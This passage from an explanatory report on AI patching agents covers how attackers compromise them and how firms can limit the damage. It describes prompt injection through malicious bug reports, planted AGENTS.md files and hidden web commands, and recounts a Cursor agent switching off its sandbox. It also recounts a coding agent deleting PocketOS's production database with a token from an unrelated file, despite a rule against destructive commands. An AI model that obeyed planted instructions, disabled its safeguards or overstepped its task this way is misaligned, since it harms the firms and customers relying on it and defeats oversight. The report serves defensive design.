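An update outside the firm's own machines can also disturb a compensating control. In October 2026, Cloudflare changed the categories that one of its products uses to detect unsafe requests to AI applications. Its *WAF Release* (2026) warned that customers' existing rules would remain valid, but that a rule naming a removed or renamed category would no longer match it. An agent that checked only whether the rule still existed and was enabled would have missed the change.

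### A restart leaves monitoring off

Some monitoring tools on Linux work only with particular versions of the kernel, the core of the operating system. The failure then unfolds as follows:

1. The agent installs a patch that includes a new kernel.
2. It restarts the server, which starts using the new kernel.
3. The monitoring tool doesn't support that version and fails to load, or loads with reduced functions.
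4. The order service works and no alarms arrive, so the agent closes the finding.

A lack of alarms is misleading here because a tool that isn't running can't raise any. An agent that pauses monitoring to install a patch and fails to resume it creates the same problem.

In October 2022, Apple's macOS Ventura update cut some security tools off from the files they needed to scan, although the settings screen could still show that the tools had permission. Apple had introduced the fault while trying to fix a vulnerability in the permission system.

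A restart can disturb a firewall. In April 2025 Microsoft confirmed that domain controllers running Windows Server 2025, which manage logins on a company's network, could load the wrong firewall profile after a restart. Some became unreachable, while others accepted connections that the correct profile would have blocked. Until Microsoft fixed the fault, administrators had to restart the network adapter each time they restarted the server. AI agents didn't cause this fault, but an agent that restarts thousands of machines would run into such faults more often.

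Small losses also add up. Suppose each monthly restart leaves monitoring off on 0.5% of the invented firm's servers, chosen at random, and nobody notices. After a year, the share without monitoring is:

1 − 0.995¹² = 0.058, or about 6%

That is roughly 580 of the 10,000 servers. The firm can find them by comparing its full inventory with the list of machines that have reported recently.

### The agent treats a partial control as complete

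An agent can also leave a control alone but trust it too much. It sees a firewall rule for the flaw, concludes that the server is safe, and postpones the patch.

A rule written to protect against a vulnerability may not block anything. On 18 November 2026 Cloudflare added six rules against a vulnerability called Java4Shell, but set them by default to log matching requests rather than block them, because some might be legitimate (Releasebot's *Application Security Updates & Release Notes* (2026)). An agent that found these rules in the console and assumed they stopped attacks would be wrong unless the customer had changed the setting to block.

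Even a rule that does block attacks rarely justifies waiting. Suppose patching the order server today costs $400 more than patching it during next month's planned maintenance. Without the rule, the chance of a break-in before then is 20%. If the rule prevents 90% of break-ins, the chance falls to 2%, and the expected loss from waiting is:

0.20 × 0.10 × $1,000,000 = $20,000

Waiting would save money only if the rule prevented more than 99.8% of break-ins. Few rules could reliably do that, because a blocked attacker can change the request and try again. Discussing PHP2Shell, Joseph Perry of the consulting firm Arcova told IT Brew that firms should patch rather than rely on a compensating control.

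The calculation changes if the patch might cause an outage. If it had a 5% chance of causing a $500,000 outage, installing it immediately would have an expected loss of $25,000, and waiting a few days to test it while the rule stays in place could be the better choice.

### Recording what each control is for

An agent is less likely to remove a control if it can look up why the control exists. The invented firm's record for upload progress might look like this on 23 October:

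| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Control | `session.upload_progress.enabled=0` on the order server |
| Purpose | Stops PHP from writing to a session during an upload |
| Owner | The web platform team |
| Dependent findings | CVE-2026-109619 and CVE-2026-115560 |
| Known gaps | Doesn't fix CVE-2026-109618 and closes only one route to CVE-2026-109619 |
| Removal condition | The server has fixes for all dependent findings, 30 days have passed without a new flaw in the feature, and the owner agrees |

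With this record, the agent would have kept the feature off after installing the October patch. The November release would have met the first part of the removal condition, but phpAfterShell would have restarted the 30 days.

The agent should test each control that a change could affect, both before and after the change, because a record of the intended protection doesn't show whether it works. The firm also needs to know if a control was already broken.

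| Control | Test |
|---|---|
| Firewall rule | Try to connect from outside to a port that the rule should block |
| Web-application firewall rule | Send a harmless request that matches the attack pattern, using the site's actual field names, and check that the firewall rejects it |
| Network segmentation | Try to reach the server from a machine that shouldn't have access |
| Disabled upload progress | Upload a file slowly with the progress field included, and check that no progress data appears in the session |
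| Endpoint monitoring | Place a standard harmless test file on the server and check that an alarm reaches the central console |

The upload test has to check the session while the file is still arriving, because PHP normally deletes the progress data once the upload ends. It also has to go through the web server, because PHP's command line may use a different build and configuration file.

The firm should keep its record of a control even after removing the control. In the constructed scenario, the agent re-enabled upload progress one day before PHP announced CVE-2026-115560. If the agent had searched its records of removed controls when the advisory came out, it could have turned the feature off again that day.

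## How an attacker takes over an agent

An attacker can deliberately cause the failures that agents cause by mistake. Vulnerability agents are unusually exposed because their job is to read what outsiders write. Anyone can send the invented firm a vulnerability report. The firm's agent also reads open-source code, issue threads, web advisories and scanner output. Scanner output may repeat file names or error messages that an attacker chose. An agent is compromised once an attacker influences its instructions, tools, credentials or software.

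### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent will follow them. This works because a language model receives the operator's instructions and the outside material as one sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins, and the model is trained to prioritize the operator's instructions, but this is a learned tendency that can fail. A database, by contrast, can receive a command and a customer's data separately, so it doesn't run the data as a command.

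*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which covers 116 papers, traces every attack on agents' use of tools to misplaced trust. The agent treats content it has read as if it came from the person it works for.

Malicious instructions are harder to guard against in vulnerability work because the genuine material is also full of instructions. A bug report explains how to reproduce the bug, and an advisory tells administrators which setting to change. An agent that ignored all of them couldn't do its job, so it has to judge which ones serve its task. A malicious request is hard to recognise when it looks like part of the repair.

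### Three routes to a compromised agent

Hostile text is only one way to compromise an agent. An attacker can also tamper with the software it runs or steal its credentials.

| Route | What the attacker must control | Signs it may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in the agent's inputs | Something the agent will read, such as a bug report, a code comment or a web page | The agent does things the ticket doesn't call for, such as changing its own settings |
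| A compromised tool or dependency | A release, a version label or a maintainer's account | Code that doesn't match the reviewed version, and connections to unfamiliar servers |
| Stolen credentials | A password, key or token that the agent uses | Activity under the agent's account that is missing from the agent's own log |

Attackers can combine these routes. A hostile file may persuade an agent to install a malicious package, which then steals its credentials.

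Their aims also differ. An attacker may want a dangerous flaw marked harmless, a harmful patch accepted, or the use of the agent's access.

### Getting a dangerous flaw marked harmless

Making the agent dismiss a real vulnerability requires the least control, because the attacker doesn't need the agent to run anything. Suppose the agent is deciding whether the order server's image library is exploitable. One false statement in the library's documentation, for example about which features are on by default, could lead it to answer "not affected".

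The closest measurement comes from agents that diagnose faults in running systems. In an experiment described by Shahriar and colleagues, researchers planted misleading text in the logs and measurements these agents read. The attack succeeded 90% of the time on average against agents using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and it got past three prompt injection detectors. Those models are old, and diagnosing a fault is different from judging exploitability, so the figure can't be applied directly to a current triage agent.

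### Getting a vulnerable patch accepted

A malicious bug report can lead an agent to fix a real bug and add a new vulnerability in the same patch. Chen, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, using 300 repair tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in open-source projects. They assumed that the project merges a patch automatically once it passes the tests, or that a careless reviewer approves it. The attacker could submit a report but couldn't directly change the code, the tests or the agent.

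SWExploit starts from a genuine bug report, keeps its description, and adds false technical details that make extra code look necessary for the fix. That code runs only on a particular input, so the project's tests never reach it. SWExploit then analyzes the agent's patch and revises the report, up to ten times.

The researchers tried 12 combinations of agent and model. Between 71% and 91% of the patches that fixed the bug also contained the vulnerability. The 91% is less alarming than it sounds, because it came from a weak model that fixed only 11% of the bugs. The share of all tasks that ended with a working but vulnerable patch was:

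Simple agent with Gemini 2.0 Flash: 0.11 × 0.91 = 0.10, or about 10%

SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4: 0.45 × 0.87 = 0.39, or about 39%

The better repair agent was more useful to the attacker because its patches were more likely to pass the tests. Chen and colleagues also tried to trigger the vulnerabilities with inputs they wrote by hand. They succeeded for 10% to 73% of the correct patches, depending on the agent and model. The true share may be higher because they tried only a limited set of inputs.

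In a follow-up study, *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with malicious reports that weren't tailored to a particular agent. For each of 150 bugs, they wrote five reports (750 in total) requesting different kinds of weakness, such as running an attacker's commands or protecting secrets with weak cryptography. An attack succeeded if the patch passed the tests and contained working vulnerable code. This happened in 52.5% of attempts with GPT-5-Mini, 54.0% with MiniMax-M2.5 and 48.5% with a DeepSeek model.

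The researchers had revised each report until it worked on another agent, so these rates are for attacks tested in advance, though a real attacker could do the same. The malicious reports didn't make the agents noticeably worse at fixing the original bugs. GPT-5-Mini fixed more of them, 63.5% compared with 55.3%, perhaps because the added detail helped.

Trad and colleagues also reran the 2025 attack on the newer models, and it succeeded in only 18.8% to 26.4% of attempts. Among patches that fixed the bug, the success rate was about 20% to 28%, far below the original 71% to 91%. The comparison is rough because the rerun used 100 tasks and the team had to reconstruct many of the reports. The rerun suggests that newer models resist the old attack better, but the results from the 750 new reports show that this resistance doesn't extend to a different attack.

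Researchers produced all of these patches on benchmark tasks. The studies show that the attack can work, but not how often anyone tries it on a real project.

### Using the agent's access

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which the security firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, was an early case in a deployed product. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's e-mail and documents. An outsider could send the user an e-mail containing hidden instructions. If the user later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve that e-mail along with confidential material and put the material into a web address. The user's software loaded the address automatically, so the user didn't have to click on anything. Researchers demonstrated the leak. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

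Coding agents have since faced at least one real attempt. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a file that the security firm Forever Security found on a customer's computer. The file was called AGENTS.md, a name that developers use for project instructions to coding agents. It looked like engineering guidelines but contained instructions for OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious package. Forever's software blocked the attempt, and nobody knew how the file had got there.

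The company then reproduced the attack in its own tests, mostly with a harmless substitute for the malware. Codex ran the planted code in more than 90% of attempts. It first changed its own computer-wide settings so that later sessions in any project would run the code again. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, resisted that attack better, but about half the time it followed a different file that redirected its traffic to a server the researchers controlled. The traffic included the user's login token, which was enough to take over the account.

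A patching agent is exposed to such files because it opens many code repositories, any of which may contain instructions for agents. Other demonstrations have used the material that surrounds code. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, can lead an agent to sensitive data that the developer has permission to see. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) covers a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN programme in which a repository that looked clean exposed Claude Code to the same kind of attack. Researchers at Tenet Security say their version, which they call "agentjacking", can make coding agents run arbitrary code (Muncaster, 2026, *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*).

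### Compromised scanners

The Trivy case was a real attack involving a tool that a triage agent might well use. Trivy is Aqua Security's open-source vulnerability scanner, and many companies run it automatically whenever they build software, using integrations for GitHub, the code-hosting service. The sequence of events below comes from The Hacker News' *Trivy Security Scanner GitHub Actions Breached, 75 Tags Hijacked* (2026), @IT's *OSSセキュリティスキャンツールTrivyにサイバー攻撃でクレデンシャル情報窃取マルウェアを拡散 その経緯とは* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trivy Supply Chain Attack Expands With New Compromised Docker Images*.

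| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February | A bot exploits a misconfigured build process and steals a powerful access token |
| 1 March | Aqua discloses the break-in and replaces its credentials, but incompletely |
| 19 March | Attackers redirect the version tags of two GitHub integrations to malicious code and publish a malicious scanner, version 0.69.4. Aqua removes the malicious files the same day |
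| 22 March | Two more malicious versions appear on Docker Hub, a site that distributes packaged software |

A version tag points to a particular state of the code, and anyone with enough access to the repository can move it. The attackers moved nearly all the tags of the main integration (75 of 76 according to The Hacker News, 76 of 77 according to @IT). A company that had used the same version for months could therefore start running malicious code without updating anything.

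Version 0.69.4 ran the genuine scanner alongside malware that collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, so a working scan was no sign of safety. Signs of the compromise included connections to a domain whose name imitated Aqua's. If the malware had succeeded, it might also have left a repository called "tpcp-docs" in the victim's own GitHub account. The versions on Docker Hub had no matching release on GitHub. Attackers also altered dozens of Aqua's internal repositories in about two minutes, which suggests they used a script.

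The attackers wanted credentials, but because they controlled the scanner's code, they could presumably also have made it leave out findings. An agent that relied on the scanner would then have missed those flaws without reading any hostile text.

Aqua said its commercial products were unaffected. Cory Michal of the software company AppOmni said the malware reached thousands of organisations and that the attackers were using the credentials they had stolen, according to IT Brew's *Supply-chain attack against open source projects could have big impact* (2026). In August, TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* linked a poisoned security scanner to the breach of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models.

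### Stolen credentials

An attacker who steals an agent's credentials can act as the agent without deceiving the model. Malware increasingly looks for these credentials. Shai-Hulud, which steals secrets from developers, now searches 469 locations, including AI tools' configuration files, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations* (2026).

An attacker can also tamper with a tool by stealing a single account. In a real attack reported in October 2026, a hacker used a developer's GitHub account to replace the release files of an OVHcloud command-line tool with malware that steals secrets. Researchers traced the account's compromise back to March (Kovacs, 2026, *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI*).

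Replacing stolen credentials offers no protection if the attacker can still read the machine where the new ones are stored. Aqua's vice president of open source said the company's replacement of its credentials "wasn't atomic", meaning that it didn't happen all at once, and that the attackers may have seen the new tokens. If the invented firm suspects a theft, it should stop the agent and revoke every credential the agent could reach before issuing new ones.

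### What input filtering catches

Simple filters do badly against malicious bug reports. Chen and colleagues tested one that looks for unnatural wording, and it did worse than guessing. A detector for harmful content caught almost nothing, because the reports contain nothing offensive. Rewording each report before the agent read it lowered the share of correct patches that were vulnerable only from 80% to 76% in one setup and from 74% to 73% in another.

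Trad and colleagues tested stronger checks on their 750 reports and the resulting patches. Semgrep and Bandit are static analysis tools.

| Check | Share of attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Bandit examines the patch | 10–13% |
| Semgrep examines the patch | 32–40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the report | About 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the report, the patch and the static analysis results | About 70% |

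The first two rows show the share of successful attacks that each tool flagged. The last two are estimates based on the study's accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms). These estimates assume that the researchers mixed the 750 malicious reports with the 150 genuine ones and, for the last row, judged every resulting patch that passed the tests.

The researchers emphasise accuracy, which was 66.0% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the reports. Accuracy is as poor a measure here as on VEX-Bench, because calling every report malicious would have scored 83%. Claude wrongly flagged only about 2% of the genuine reports. If the invented firm received 1,000 reports, 10 of them malicious, Claude would catch 6 of the malicious ones, miss 4, and flag about 20 genuine ones, a manageable number for a person to check.

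A determined attacker can try again, however. If 40% of malicious reports pass the filter and half of those produce a vulnerable patch, each attempt has about a 20% chance of success. Over five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.672, or about 67%

The attacker can also adapt. The check that combined the report, the patch and the static analysis results was 98.1% accurate against the reconstructed 2025 attack but 75.8% against the new one. Shahriar and colleagues cite a study in which attacks designed to evade eight defences for agents got past all eight. A filter is worth having because it is cheap and stops careless attempts, but it isn't a reason for the firm to give an agent more authority.

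### Separating the reader from the actor

The firm can instead split the agent in two. One component reads the vulnerability report but has no tools or credentials. It returns only a few fields in a fixed format, such as the CVE number, the affected version and the name of the faulty function. A second component has the tools but receives only those fields. An instruction in the report to install a package then cannot directly reach the component that could install it, as long as the program between them rejects anything outside the expected format.

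This separation protects the agent's access better than its judgement. If the reading component accepts a false claim and fills in "not reachable", the second component will still close the finding. Separation also helps less with patch writing, because the patch writer needs a detailed description of the bug, and SWExploit hides its request in those details. The firm can still keep the patch writer away from production credentials and stop it from merging its own work.

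Neither Chen and colleagues nor Trad and colleagues tested this kind of separation, so their figures don't show how many of these attacks it would stop. Shahriar and colleagues found that stronger protection consistently takes more time and computation, and they cite a 97-task benchmark on which defences made agents less able to finish their work. Another option is to repair the specific conditions that attacks rely on. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent Hacks Agents* that this lowered attack success by 41 percentage points on one benchmark of Claude Code and Codex running open-weight models.

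The agent must not be able to remove whatever boundary the firm chooses. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes another demonstration by Forever, in which a web page contained a hidden command for the agent in Cursor, a code editor. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack didn't work every time, and Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October. For a patching agent, the boundary should be set in the operating system or the network, under an account the agent can't change.

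Asking a person to approve each action is a weaker safeguard than it appears. In the Cursor demonstration, approval took a single keypress. Gal Weizman of Forever said that developers routinely accept the prompt to trust a project because the tools are unusable otherwise. Forever sells protection against such attacks, but developers still can't give informed approval if the prompt doesn't show what the agent is about to do.

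### Checking the agent's tools

A filter on bug reports can't detect that an attacker has tampered with the agent's scanner. Chu argues more generally that a control on one part of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another part. A firm therefore needs separate checks on the software its agent runs.

The most useful precaution against attacks like the one on Trivy, and one that Aqua recommends, is to refer to a tool by its commit hash rather than by a version tag. An attacker can move a tag to different code, but a commit hash is a fingerprint calculated from the code and its history, so changed code has a different hash. This protects users only if their software checks that the code it receives matches the hash. In September 2026 the security firm AIR Security disclosed a flaw called Plugin4Shell in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes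 the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that these agents requested a plugin by its hash but never checked the code they received against it.

A malicious package can have valid provenance, which is a signed record of how and where the package was built. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes a malicious release with valid provenance from npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. Checking provenance can expose a file that came from an unexpected source, but it can't detect malicious code that went through the project's usual build process.

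IT Brew also passes on advice to wait until a package release is at least a week old, so that researchers have time to find problems. Waiting a week would have kept out Trivy 0.69.4, which Aqua removed within a day. It would not have stopped the moved tags, because those versions looked old, or the package named in the planted AGENTS.md file, which belonged to a campaign that went unnoticed for about two years.

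Waiting a week also conflicts with urgent patching, because CISA's directive gives federal agencies only three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. The firm can resolve most of this conflict by delaying only routine updates to the agent's own tools and installing urgent security fixes for its servers sooner. To check that the scanner still reports flaws, the firm can keep an isolated test machine with several known ones and have a separate program raise an alarm if any disappears from the results.

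## What a compromised agent can do with its privileges

The damage from a compromised agent depends mostly on its permissions. An agent that only ranks findings can mislead the people who read its rankings, but one that installs patches can do far more damage, because installing a patch means running someone else's code with administrator rights. Attackers have used patching and device-management systems to run their own code for years, and the best-documented cases involved no AI agent.

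### The privileges that patching requires

| Privilege | Why patching needs it | Harm it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator rights on servers | Replacing system files and installing packages | Reading or erasing data, installing a backdoor, switching off monitoring |
| Software distribution | Sending one patch to many machines | Running the attacker's program on every managed machine |
| Restart and configuration rights | Loading the new code and setting compensating controls | Stopping services, opening the firewall, turning a vulnerable feature back on |
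| Code-repository access | Reading the program and proposing a fix | Copying source code and any passwords stored in it, adding a vulnerability |
| Inventory of unpatched flaws | Choosing what to patch first | Learning which machines to attack and how |

Even read-only access to the inventory could help an attacker. At the invented firm, the inventory would list 1,000 open findings, the servers they affect and perhaps the reasons for postponing some patches. An attacker with this list could go straight to an unpatched server instead of scanning the network, which might raise an alarm.

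Privileges are also more dangerous in combination. Chu points out that a series of authorised actions can cause harm even if each is harmless alone. A compromised agent could look up an unpatched server, postpone its patch until the next maintenance window, and open a firewall port, supposedly for testing. An administrator might approve each of these actions, but together they expose a vulnerable server to the internet.

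### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using an example from the computing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept statistics about its use. The folder also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

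A patching agent can fail in the same way:

1. An outsider with no account at the firm sends a vulnerability report. It claims that the order server needs a certain diagnostic package.
2. The agent accepts the claim and asks the deployment system to install the package.
3. The deployment system checks whether the agent may install software on that server. It may, so the installation goes ahead.

Every access check works as designed. The deployment system knows which program made the request, but not that the idea came from an outsider.

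One remedy is to limit the agent's authority to its current task. For example, a credential issued for one ticket might permit only a named package on a named server, so a request for the diagnostic package would fail. The outsider could still cause harm within that task, such as by persuading the agent that the patch is unnecessary.

### SolarWinds and Kaseya

Two older attacks show how much an intruder gains from a trusted channel. AI agents played no part in either.

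SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that large organisations used to monitor their networks. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into the system that built Orion and added a backdoor to its updates. SolarWinds signed the updates and released them between March and June 2020. It estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed them. The attackers chose to go further into only a small share of the networks they could access. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or roughly 0.6% of 18,000.

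Kaseya VSA is a tool that IT service companies use to manage their clients' computers. On 2 July 2021 the criminal group REvil exploited flaws in VSA servers that Kaseya's customers ran themselves, and used those servers to send ransomware to the computers they managed. Kaseya said the attack directly hit fewer than 60 of its customers but reached up to 1,500 businesses downstream. Coop, a Swedish supermarket chain, had to close hundreds of shops because its tills stopped working.

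An attacker who takes over a patching agent gets reach inside one company similar to that of the SolarWinds attackers or REvil. The attacker doesn't need access to a vendor's build system, as the SolarWinds attackers did, or a working exploit for VSA, as REvil did.

### Device-management attacks in 2026

On 11 March 2026, attackers disrupted the Microsoft systems of Stryker, a US maker of medical equipment. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) cited an anonymous source who said the attackers appeared to have used Microsoft's device-management service for companies, Intune, to send a remote-wipe command to every connected device. Companies normally use this command on lost or stolen laptops and phones. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* cited another unnamed source, who said the attackers had taken over an Intune administrator's account and used it to create a new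 Global Administrator, the most powerful kind of account.

Stryker's chief executive said the attack wiped 40,000 laptops, according to MedTech Dive. BleepingComputer's *Stryker attack wiped tens of thousands of devices, no malware needed* cites an unnamed source who put the total at nearly 80,000 devices in three hours, or about 440 a minute. Both figures could be right, since the larger one may include phones. The attackers claimed more than 200,000 systems, but they had a reason to exaggerate.

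Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) describes a malicious file that let the attackers run commands and hide their activity, correcting early reports that they had used no malware. Ordering, shipping and manufacturing stopped for weeks.

On 11 November attackers abused ScreenConnect, a remote-support tool from the company ConnectWise. According to IT Masters Mag's *Ataque a ScreenConnect compromete casi 300 equipos*, the security firm Huntress found that they had installed their own remote-access software on at least 288 machines at 48 organisations. They reached about a third of the machines in the first ten minutes and all of them within about 90. A second wave two days later hit 205 machines at 41 organisations, as Splashtop's *SCKit ScreenConnect attacks* reports. (Splashtop sells a rival product.)

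Huntress traced the commands to RMM+, an extension that lets other programs control ScreenConnect. The extension relied on a shared key instead of ScreenConnect's user accounts, roles and multi-factor authentication. Two versions accepted a blank key if an administrator had never set one. RMM+ was therefore a confused deputy, because it used its authority to run commands for anyone who sent a request. ConnectWise said it had found no flaw in ScreenConnect itself. It found RMM+ or at least one of four similar extensions in about 400 partner environments and disabled all five where it could, according to Cybernews' *IT firms and their clients hit*.

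None of these accounts describes a hijacked AI agent. IT Masters Mag reports that in a separate attack on ConnectWise about a month earlier, a group Microsoft links to the Chinese state used an AI framework to automate password guessing.

### Why malicious changes look like maintenance

On an ordinary night, the hypothetical firm's agent might log in to hundreds of servers, stop services, replace program files, change settings and restart machines. An intruder spreading malware does much the same. If the intruder works through the agent, the logs also show the agent's usual account and tools, and perhaps its usual hours.

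Attackers exploit this resemblance. REvil named its malicious job in Kaseya VSA "Kaseya VSA Agent Hot-fix". The SolarWinds backdoor disguised its network traffic as Orion's. In the November attack, the malware stopped the genuine ScreenConnect program and replaced it with the attackers' copy, reusing the original's code libraries so the machine still looked normal.

Abuse of remote monitoring and management (RMM) tools appeared in 45% of Huntress's endpoint incidents in the first quarter of 2026, according to *How RMM abuse gives attackers a way in* (Markovic, 2026). The figure covers only Huntress's customers, so the share may be different elsewhere.

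One clue in the ScreenConnect attack was that commands reached machines without a matching login. A hijacked agent wouldn't leave that clue, because it logs in properly under its own account. To detect the hijacking, the firm would have to compare the agent's changes with the changes someone had approved. This check fails if the agent can write its own tickets, because it can create one to match any change.

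### PocketOS: excess authority without an attacker

An agent with too much authority can cause serious damage even if nobody attacks it. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted its production database. The company's founder gives a first-hand account in Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

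1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test environment, when it found that some credentials didn't match.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do.
3. To do so, it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed deletions.
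4. It sent one request to Railway, the company that hosted the database. Railway's programming interface (API) deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups on that volume. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. That Saturday, people were arriving to collect cars from PocketOS's customers, who had no record of the bookings, so Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

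Crane was writing roughly 30 hours after the deletion, before anyone knew whether the data had survived. Railway later reported, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that it had recovered the whole database. Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable.

The two accounts also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted and that each gave full control. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but that this one covered the entire account. He conceded that the steps for creating a token hadn't made the choice obvious. Both have a point, because a token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the deletion, but the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists can still delete things wherever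 they work.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A language model writes such an explanation after the event, and it may not describe what led to the action, though Crane calls it a confession. The agent went ahead despite a rule in its instructions against destructive commands. The token determined what the agent could delete, and an attacker who had hijacked the agent could have used the same token.

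### How far an agent can reach in an hour

Suppose the invented firm's agent can change 50 servers a minute and someone stops it after an hour. The number of servers affected is:

50 × 60 = 3,000, or 30% of the firm's 10,000

Now suppose the deployment system lets the agent change at most 200 servers per authorisation. The agent reaches the cap after four minutes and can't continue until someone issues another authorisation.

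| Agent stopped after | No cap | Cap of 200 | Cap of 200, but the agent can authorise itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 minutes | 500 | 200 | 500 |
| 1 hour | 3,000 | 200 | 3,000 |
| 3 hours 20 minutes | 10,000 | 200 | 10,000 |

The last column assumes that self-authorisation takes no time. The agent would need only 15 authorisations to change 3,000 servers, so the cap would achieve nothing.

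After the Stryker attack, CISA (2026) urged organisations to require approval from a second administrator account for sensitive actions, including device wipes and changes to scripts. But an attacker who can create administrator accounts may be able to use one to give the second approval. The agent therefore shouldn't be able to create accounts, grant roles or change the cap. The deployment system also has to enforce the cap, because the agent may break a limit that is only written in its instructions.

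The cap slows legitimate patching. Covering all 10,000 servers takes 50 authorisations. If each takes ten minutes, they add 500 minutes to the 200 minutes of installation, so the rollout takes nearly 12 hours.

A limit on how many servers an agent can affect doesn't protect the most important ones. The order system runs on ten servers, so an agent could destroy all of them and use only 5% of its allowance. PocketOS lost its database through a single request. The firm needs a separate, lower limit for critical groups, such as one order server at a time.

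A cap is also less effective against harm that appears late. The SolarWinds backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation. If the firm authorised 200 servers a day and saw nothing wrong for 14 days, a similar backdoor would reach 2,800 servers.

### Separate identities for triage and deployment

If the firm separates the agent that reads reports from the one that acts on them, it should also give them different accounts. The triage account can then read the inventory but not change a server, and the deployment account can install approved packages but not open the reports. Czarniak recommends giving each agent its own narrowly limited identity, tied to a person accountable for it.

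CISA advises limiting both the actions a role permits and the devices it covers. A role that installs patches needs to install packages and restart machines, but it doesn't need to wipe devices or create administrator accounts. Removing the wipe command isn't enough if the agent can still run arbitrary scripts, because a script can also erase a disk.

An attacker who takes over the triage agent can still dismiss a dangerous flaw or copy the list of unpatched machines. One who takes over the deployment agent can still break the servers it is authorised to patch. The separation also fails if one agent can read the other's credentials, so the agents should run in isolated environments. Mondoo's co-founder argues in TechRadar that a staging agent should never receive credentials that work in production. At PocketOS, such credentials were in a file the agent could open, although the company hadn't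 deliberately given them to it.

If the deployment agent collects approved work every 15 minutes, the separation delays a patch by at most 15 minutes, which matters little even under CISA's three-day deadline.

### Short-lived credentials

A credential that expires after 15 minutes is useless to someone who finds it in a file the next day. But a thief who gets it as soon as it is issued could change 750 servers before it expires, at a rate of 50 a minute, unless the credential also lists the servers it works on.

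Making credentials expire does little to stop an attacker who controls the agent, because the agent can keep requesting new ones. The service that issues them should therefore check each request against an approved change and refuse credentials for any server the change doesn't cover.

Attackers can also use a compromised server to attack the agent that patches it. The malware in the ScreenConnect attack included code to steal a technician's session when the technician connected to an infected machine, and then use it to reach other customers, though Huntress saw no successful attempt. A patching agent runs the same risk whenever it logs in to a compromised server. If it uses a different credential for each server, a stolen one won't work on the others.

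Issuing new credentials for each batch of 200 servers takes little time. If each set takes five seconds, the 50 batches add about four minutes to the rollout. A bigger problem is that patching stops whenever the issuing service is down, so the firm needs an emergency procedure that a person controls.

### Signed patches

A publisher signs a patch with a private key, and servers use the matching public key to check that nobody has changed the patch since. The server should make this check itself, because a compromised agent could skip it. The server should also refuse unsigned scripts, because the agent could use one to make the same changes as a tampered patch.

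A checksum, a short value calculated from a file, is weaker than a signature because anyone who can replace both the file and the expected value can make them match. Attackers did this to AOMEI Backupper, a Windows backup program. Help Net Security's *AOMEI Backupper servers hijacked for minutes at a time to push backdoor* (2026) reports that between April and July 2026 they repeatedly altered configuration files on the company's servers for five to ten minutes at a time, then restored the originals. One file specified a package's download location and expected checksum. The attackers changed both, so the malicious package passed the check.

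In *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise*, Santharam, Kumar and Somasundaram (2026) identify the gap as a program's failure to cryptographically authenticate its configuration files. A signature on those files would have exposed the change, unless the attackers also had the signing key.

Even a brief change to an update server can reach many machines. If the invented firm's 10,000 servers each checked a tampered update service once a day at a random time, a ten-minute window would reach about:

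10,000 × 10 / 1,440 = 69 servers

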